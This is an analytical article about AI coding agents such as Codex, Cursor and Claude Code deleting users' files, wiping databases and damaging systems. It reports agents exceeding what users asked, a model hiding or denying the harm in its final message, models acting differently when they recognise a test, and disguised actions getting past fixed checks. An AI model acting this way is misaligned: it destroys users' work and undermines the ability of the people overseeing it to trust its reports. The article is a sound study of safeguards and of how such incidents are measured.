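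Guarding against accidental entry into full-access mode is sensible, but it's unclear whose loss this change would have prevented. Renascence calls accidental entry a key condition of the original incident. But Shumer acknowledged using the mode, and neither he nor the Windows user described entering it by accident. OpenAI may have found other cases in its investigation.

Safety training could help prevent losses like the three in July, including Kudish's, because it affects what the model tries to do, but it can't guarantee that any given command will be safe. In September, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. On Vaughan's figures, half of Sol's rate would still be about three times GPT-5.5's, if the two simulations are comparable. OpenAI also acknowledged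 that models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

### Who was responsible?

Many commenters on Slashdot's report blamed the users. One commenter said that anyone who gives an agent full access is at fault for what it deletes, and compared it to leaving a toddler alone with industrial chemicals. This criticism has some merit, because OpenAI turned the sandbox on by default and users had to choose full access. Shumer would probably have kept most of his files if he had left the sandbox on, and Lemos had let an agent work where it could reach production data.

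Other commenters replied that average users had made these choices, and that a product for average users has to be safe for them. Months earlier, a user in the Windows thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had argued more specifically that moving and deleting files is a normal part of a coding agent's job, so its maker can predict that some deletions will go wrong. That user wanted a preview before any large deletion, and a Stop button that really ends the running command and everything it has started.

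OpenAI's Sottiaux said the deletions were "of course not how we want the system to behave", even for someone who had turned off the safeguards. That's the right standard, because no user who turns on full access is asking the agent to delete their home folder, even though nothing will stop it from doing so. The setting determined how much Sol could destroy, but the model's mistake caused the deletions.

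The settings also can't explain why several reports came within a week of a new model's release, since full-access mode was months old by then. The mode was already dangerous, as the Windows losses in March show, but OpenAI's own tests had found that Sol overstepped more often than the model it replaced. Vaughan accepts that the model supplies the ability and the harness supplies the limits, and says this isn't a criticism of OpenAI. That arrangement is harder to accept because OpenAI offered a mode that removes most of the limits. In April, Trębacz and colleagues had described that mode as removing friction "at the expense of oversight", so OpenAI knew why people were choosing it.

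Sottiaux's phrase "honest mistake" annoyed several Slashdot commenters, one of whom missed the days when companies called such things bugs. Willison did call it a "pretty gnarly" bug. The word matters a little, because people forgive an honest mistake but expect the maker to fix a bug. Sottiaux also said that the deletions happened "extremely rarely", but gave no count of the people who had used Sol in full-access mode. Public reports may miss some cases, since people who lose files at work may not be free to post about it.

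## Did destructive incidents become rarer?

Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether destructive incidents became rarer. Public reports of agents causing harm by accident increased in 2026, but people were also using agents more. None of the vendors covered here has released a count of destructive incidents together with the total number of agent sessions.

It helps to ask three things separately: whether reports fell, whether the rate per session fell, and whether a particular product change caused the fall. Reports are a poor guide to the rate because they depend on two other quantities as well:

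reports = sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents that someone reports

The figures in this table are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 50 million |
| Destructive incidents per 10,000 sessions | 1 | 0.4 |
| Destructive incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that users report in public | 5% | 5% |
| Public reports | 50 | 100 |

Reports of lost work can double even when each session is 60% less likely to end in a loss, if users run five times as many sessions and report the same share of incidents. News coverage can raise the number further. If there were 2,000 incidents in the second year and stories about wiped laptops led users to report 10% of them, there would be 200 reports. Complaints can also fall while agents delete just as much, if users can undo more of the deletions.

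Even if the rate of destructive incidents did fall, the drop alone wouldn't show why. A vendor that releases a sandbox and a more careful model in the same month can't tell from the total number of incidents which one helped.

### What the public counts measure

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) come closest to a yearly count in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. They searched the web for incidents involving AI agents and found 253, of which 199 met their criteria. One criterion was that an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Incidents with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times as many per month.

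Only 67 of those 199 incidents involved coding agents. The rest included browser agents, personal assistants and programs that pay out cryptocurrency. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 28 caused no real-world harm. Most of those 28 came from vendors' tests of their own models, so part of the rise may be due to vendors publishing more. Data loss was the most common real-world harm, in 32 of 72 cases, but the yearly figures don't separate it from other harms. The researchers also warn that their collection probably over-represents incidents people like to write about.

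GitHub issues provide more relevant evidence. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 issues from the public trackers of 13 coding tools and models. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations, meaning irreversible commands that deleted data, code or system files without authorization.

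The monthly figures count labels for every kind of failure, including leaked passwords and false claims of success, and one issue can have several labels. The total rose from 47 in June 2025 to 182 in August, fell to 99 in October, and rose again to 179 in December. That second rise makes it unlikely that Claude Code's checkpoints, introduced in late September, explain the low October figure. The data ends in January 2026, before Anthropic introduced auto mode, OpenAI introduced Auto-review or Cursor changed its recommended default.

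Al Hasan and Biswas say they can't estimate the chance of failure per task, because they collected only failures, not sessions that went well. The 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected have the same limitation.

The two best-known public databases of AI incidents don't provide a usable count of destructive incidents over time either. The AI Incident Database groups public reports into incidents and labels the systems involved. Its page for the label *LLM-integrated code assistants* lists four incidents: the Replit deletion, two of the July 2026 Codex deletions, and a ransomware operator's use of Cursor to help break into companies. The database lists the PocketOS deletion under other labels, such as "Cursor" and "AI agent systems". Counting incidents under the code-assistant label would therefore include a crime unrelated to accidental deletion and leave out one of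 the best-documented accidents.

The OECD's monitor automatically gathers news articles and groups them by event. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* combines several developers' losses in one entry, while PocketOS has its own. Deletions that no news outlet covers don't appear. The monitor's AI-generated descriptions can also preserve early mistakes. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, though Jason Lemkin recovered his records with a rollback.

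Totals for all kinds of AI are even less relevant. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) repeats figures from Stanford's AI Index, which counted 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes only cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, so a stray `~/` in an otherwise reasonable command wouldn't qualify. METR took 21 of the 44 from Anthropic's system cards, and a vendor that published less would have fewer entries.

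Different collections of incidents can suggest opposite trends. The security company Adversa AI picked nine deletions from June 2025 to July 2026, and eight of them happened in 2025.

| Collection | Earlier count | Later count | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, incidents without an attacker | 13 in 2025 | 77 in January–October 2026 | Up about sevenfold per month |
| Al Hasan and Biswas, labels for all failures | 47 in June 2025 | 179 in December 2025 | Up almost fourfold |
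| AI Incident Database, code-assistant label | 1 in 2025 | 3 in 2026, including the ransomware case | Up |
| Adversa AI, selected deletions | 8 in June–December 2025 | 1 in January–July 2026 | Down sharply |

The last row reflects how Adversa AI selected its cases. It chose them to illustrate an argument, and its list leaves out PocketOS, the Cowork photos and the July Codex deletions, all from 2026. Someone who read only that list could conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

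The most careful source, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), doesn't infer a trend in failure rates from its 487 records of agent-related events, which include 92 failures without an attacker. The registry has no count of how many agents were running, and its yearly totals depend on the mix of accidents, security disclosures and researchers' demonstrations. The paper cites a similar caution from NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, whose reports can't show how often incidents happen overall or establish a stable trend.

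Of the 336 records that Kumar and colleagues analyse most closely, 24% involved real harm, but this share depends heavily on which sources are included. Removing the 75 records from one website raises it to 31%.

There is no public data on how the number of destructive incidents by coding agents has changed over time. The existing counts show that agents kept destroying users' work after the main safeguards arrived, but not how often.

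### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic has published the only real-world comparison of outcomes with and without one of these safeguards. The company compared Claude Code users who approved actions themselves with users who let the automatic reviewer do it, using sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. The comparison measured harmful actions in users' own work, unlike the tester study described earlier, which tested whether people spotted a staged command.

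The company started with sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only those from accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

- The first scale measured the severity of the harm. A fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7. Irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code, scored 10.
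- The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This matters because a user who orders the agent to drop a table hasn't suffered an accident.

Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

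This result is useful because both groups worked during the same two months, so a change in press coverage can't explain the gap, and because the grading was based on what the agent had actually done. There are good reasons to doubt that auto mode caused the whole difference, but if it did, moving someone from manual approval to auto mode would cut this kind of harm by about 60%.

The biggest problem is that the percentages describe flagged sessions, not all sessions, and Anthropic didn't say what share of sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At 6.3%, manual mode would have 63 harmful sessions, and at 2.4%, auto mode would have 72. Auto mode would then have the higher overall rate, even though it looks much safer in the comparison.

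The result reverses if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as other sessions. There's no particular reason to think it did. It could also have flagged them less often, which would make auto mode's advantage bigger than it looks. Publishing the ratio of the two flagging rates would settle this.

The users also chose their mode. Those who turned on auto mode in May might have been more experienced, or more careful with backups and passwords, than those who kept the default, which would make auto mode look better than it is. They may also have given the agent harder and longer jobs, which would have the opposite effect. The comparison doesn't show which effect was larger.

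Many users had written allow rules, so some harmful actions in the manual-approval group may have run without a prompt. Anthropic also gives no result for full-access mode, the comparison that matters most for the many people who had switched the prompts off.

The grader is another weak point. It had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, and the mistakes auto mode's reviewer makes are often on that same question. If the grader made the same mistakes, it would count some of auto mode's failures as actions the user had requested. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session used could have tested for this, but Anthropic doesn't report such a check.

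Including only accounts that share their data may leave out companies with strict data rules, some of which have the most valuable databases. Severity 7 also covers harms other than deletion, such as leaks, which could account for part of the gap.

Anthropic gave no session counts for this comparison. Five harmful sessions out of 79 and two out of 83 would produce the same percentages, and a difference of three sessions could easily be due to chance. The real sample was probably larger, given how many people use Claude Code, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the uncertainty without the counts.

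The comparison makes it somewhat more likely that auto mode reduces serious harm relative to ordinary manual approval. It doesn't include an earlier period, so it can't show whether Claude Code as a whole became safer between 2025 and 2026.

### Losses reported after the changes

Individual reports can't show how often agents destroy users' work, but they can show whether a safeguard failed. They can do so only if the safeguard existed at the time, was switched on and covered the agent's action, and if someone established what caused the loss. Very few reports meet all four conditions.

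In the undated forum thread *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, an app's owner said Replit's agent had deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after the owner had told it never to do so again. The owner had waited 24 hours for support and feared that the recovery window would close. Another user replied that the agent shouldn't be able to touch production at all now, and asked whether the owner was using the development database for live customers, so the thread came after Replit introduced separate development and production databases.

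If the customer's records were in the database that the agent was free to change, the separation existed but didn't protect them. If they were in a properly separated production database, the complaint would point to a serious flaw. The thread doesn't establish which database held the records. Another reply blamed vague prompting, which may have contributed to the deletion but shouldn't have been enough to expose production data.

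*Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, from July 2026, describes a much clearer case. A Windows user asked Cursor's agent to rename two repositories and package one of them as a zip file. The agent ran a packaging script it had written in an earlier session. By default, the script put its output in the folder where the user kept daily notes and projects, and it emptied that folder before copying anything in.

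The agent then tried to restore the folder by downloading the user's copy from GitHub. The restore looked successful, but the copy contained only the basic structure because the user had deliberately kept the personal notes out of git.

Cursor's staff accepted this account and called the problem a known limitation. The deletion checks cover file operations and shell commands but not the code inside a script, so they couldn't have caught this deletion. The user didn't say whether File-Deletion Protection was on. Staff recommended turning it on, but warned that it wouldn't stop a script like this one. They gave no date for a fix.

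The March threads had exposed other gaps in the same settings. Cursor had fixed one of them by the summer, but the settings still did not stop a deletion inside a script. A sandbox might not have helped either, since the agent appears to have been working in the notes folder.

*On August 12, 2026, between approximately 21:48 and 21:55, a recursive deletion* describes damage to the root of a Windows user's C: drive, Program Files and other folders while the user was running the Codex app. The visible task that day mainly involved a broken plugin for CorelDRAW, a drawing program. The user couldn't find the command that deleted the files and was careful not to claim a cause.

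A working sandbox should have blocked a deletion like this. But the user didn't say which permission mode was on, and wrote only that an agent should ask first "even when broad permissions are enabled". The post also doesn't include the app's version, so the deletion could have happened before or after OpenAI changed its deletion checks in August.

A Claude Code user reported a loss on September 19, five weeks after auto mode became the default on most individual plans. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* page, the user had authorised the agent to repair isolated copies of some software. A subagent allegedly followed junctions, which are Windows folders that redirect to another location, out of the copies and into the real project. It deleted about 48,000 files and the project's git history in 103 seconds.

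The explanation is plausible. A command that appears to delete part of a copy can delete the original if a junction connects them, and a reviewer that reads only the command might not notice. But nobody has independently verified the account, and the database entry doesn't include the permission mode.

The loss of a Mac user's Documents folder during a Codex task on September 22, described earlier, seems at first to be the strongest evidence against a safeguard, because the sandbox was on and the folder was outside the permitted area. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the poster adds that Codex was set to ask for approval, the task was to fill in an Excel template, and there was no backup.

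But the poster suspects that the app itself moved the files during setup. If so, the sandbox didn't fail, because it never applied to the app. OpenAI would have to examine the full log to find out what moved them.

The most recent report is from November, when a GitHub user, lasertiger, posted *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. (Systemd starts and manages services on most Linux machines.) The title also mentions random scripts and a cost of more than $10,000. The user was running Codex 0.166.0 with the model GPT-6 Sol on an Amazon server.

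The July fixes were months old by then, but they mainly concerned deleted files. A sandbox limited to a project folder would normally stop a command from rebooting a server or damaging systemd. Codex probably needed wider access to do the job, which would have left the rest of the machine unprotected. This explanation is inferred from the task, since the title and version details don't establish the cause.

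| Report | Relevant protection | Was it on? | Did it cover the action? | Cause established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, undated | Separate databases | Unclear | Only if the records were in the production database | No |
| Cursor, July 2026 | File-Deletion Protection | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Codex, August 2026 | Sandbox | Unclear | Yes, if on | No |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Automatic reviewer | Unclear | Probably | The user blames junctions, but nobody has verified this |
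| Codex, September 2026 | Sandbox | Yes, according to the log | Only if an agent's command did it | No |
| Codex, November 2026 | Sandbox | Unclear | Probably not, given the task | No |

None of the six cases demonstrates that a protection failed to stop something it was designed to stop. But five of the causes remain unproven, so such a failure can't be ruled out in those cases. The Cursor case proves that a user could lose work through a gap the vendor knew about.

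### Other reasons for the number to change

The most obvious alternative explanation for the rise in reports is that people used agents more. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that coding agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of newly created projects, and had written almost all of the code in a large proportion of them. It also found signs of considerable agent activity that its methods couldn't detect. If use grew sevenfold, that could explain the sevenfold rise in reports that Wang and colleagues found, even if the rate of incidents stayed the same. But the study of GitHub projects doesn't measure sessions, so it can't show whether use grew that much.

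Sessions also became longer. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption, and a longer session has more commands that can go wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a session in 2025 had 50 commands, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying something. About one session in 2,000 would include a loss. If a session in 2026 has 500 commands, each with a 1 in 400,000 chance, about one session in 800 would include a loss. The user would be two and a half times as likely to lose something in a session, even though the risk per command had fallen by three quarters.

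Someone deciding whether to leave an agent running overnight needs to know the risk per session, but an engineer checking whether a new rule works needs the risk per command, or perhaps per completed task, since one long session may replace ten short ones.

A new model can raise or lower the rate of destructive incidents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often than the model it replaced, and the July deletions followed within days of its release. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, labels for failures in which the agent lost track of earlier instructions or the state of the project fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. They suggest that models with longer memories may be responsible, but can't confirm it because users rarely record the model version. If a vendor had released a new safeguard that autumn, it could have credited the safeguard with the same decline.

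Press attention affects how many incidents become public because it encourages other people to come forward. One unverified post about the 48,000 deleted files led to articles in SC Media UK (*AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*) and TechRadar (*48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). On both Cursor's and OpenAI's forums, somebody was replying to victims and collecting accounts of agents that had gone too far.

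Attention also brings in reports with weaker evidence. One poster in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* believed that deletions had spread to a phone and to colleagues' devices. Cloud syncing might explain part of that, but a researcher counting posts would give this one the same weight as a report with a full log. News stories can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues found a headline attributing the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

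Other incidents go unreported because the user doesn't notice them. When Wang and colleagues ran agents in simulated versions of past incidents, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A user who trusts that message may discover weeks later that files are missing and never connect the loss with the agent.

### What experiments show about causes

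Controlled tests avoid most of these problems because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matching version that removed only the supposed cause. For the Replit deletion, they made a project whose tests used the production database. In this test, the user reported a broken search, and an agent that ran the project's tests to check its fix would wipe 1,206 live records.

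Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In a matching version where the tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 sessions. This is good evidence that the shared database, and not just a careless model, caused the loss. It supports the change Replit made in 2025 but doesn't show how many losses Replit has prevented, which depends on how many customers keep their live data in the protected database.

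Instructions were less effective in the same experiments. In the simulations that had gone wrong most often, the harm rate was still between 67% and 80% when the user's message repeated the rule. A warning attached to the output of each command worked better if it named both the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. With that warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions.

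Asking the user for confirmation worked best, with no harm in any session. But the "user" was a program that approved only what the task required, whereas the people in Anthropic's tester study approved most of the dangerous commands. The result is therefore an upper limit on how well confirmation prompts work with real users.

Fixed checks on commands, spending and access let harm through in 2% to 5% of sessions. When the researchers disguised forbidden actions to avoid the checks, the rate rose to between 10% and 43%, depending on the model. Most accidental deletions won't be disguised, but Cursor's packaging script disguised one unintentionally.

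The tests also show that a better model can prevent a loss without any change to the product. Wang and colleagues ran ten of the destructive cases in the actual Codex and Claude Code products, with approval prompts turned off. In one case, the Mac held only empty placeholders for documents stored in iCloud. Both products destroyed files in every run of that case, because the agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Neither product caused harm in the other nine cases, including the Replit one.

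A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, no longer made the placeholder mistake in the researchers' own harness. On the 63 simulations it completed, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older or rival models. Sonnet 5.5 had built most of the simulations, which might have made their traps easier for it to recognise. Still, a vendor that switched its users to this model and added a deletion check in the same update could easily credit the check with improvements that came from the model.

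Across all the simulations, differences between the five main models explained 2% of the variation in harm, while differences between the situations explained 75%. This is a reason to change what an agent can access rather than wait for a better model. But the researchers chose the situations because something had already gone wrong in them, so the harm rates don't apply to ordinary work.

### The data that would settle it

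Vendors could answer most of this question from their own logs. They would first need a fixed definition of a destructive incident, such as an agent deleting or overwriting, without being asked, something that existed before the session. They should record separately whether the user got the data back, because otherwise a better rewind command would make the agent look more careful.

They would then need to publish the number of sessions, commands and incidents, broken down by permission mode, model, operating system and product version. Full-access sessions have to be included, because a safeguard can look more effective than it is if the sample leaves out users who turned it off because it annoyed them. The sessions should be sampled at random rather than taken from those a safety system has already flagged, and people who don't know the permission mode should check some of the model's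 grading.

Detecting a drop in destructive incidents would require a large sample. Suppose one session in 10,000 includes a destructive incident and a new safeguard halves that rate. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 470,000 sessions with the safeguard and as many without it, by the usual calculation for comparing two proportions. Those sessions would include only about 24 incidents with the safeguard and 47 without it. A vendor with millions of users can collect that many sessions, but outside researchers can't assemble such a sample from forum posts.

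Ideally, a vendor would test a new default by assigning it to users at random. Anthropic may already have data nearly as good, because Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in for a while after it changed the default for other users in August 2026. Anthropic could compare how the incident rate changed in the two groups.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rate of destructive incidents fell from 10 to 6 per 100,000 sessions for users with the new default, and from 10 to 9 for Enterprise customers over the same weeks. New models and other general changes would explain a fall of about 1, and the new default probably caused the remaining fall of about 3. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which Anthropic could check against earlier months.

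A vendor could isolate the effect of harness changes more cheaply by running the ten destructive cases that Wang and colleagues ran in Codex and Claude Code on an old and a new version of its product, with the same model and the default protections on. Rerunning the researchers' full set of simulations cost between $0.54 and $47 per model. This test would show which losses the new version prevents, but the vendor would still need its session logs to find out how often those situations arise.
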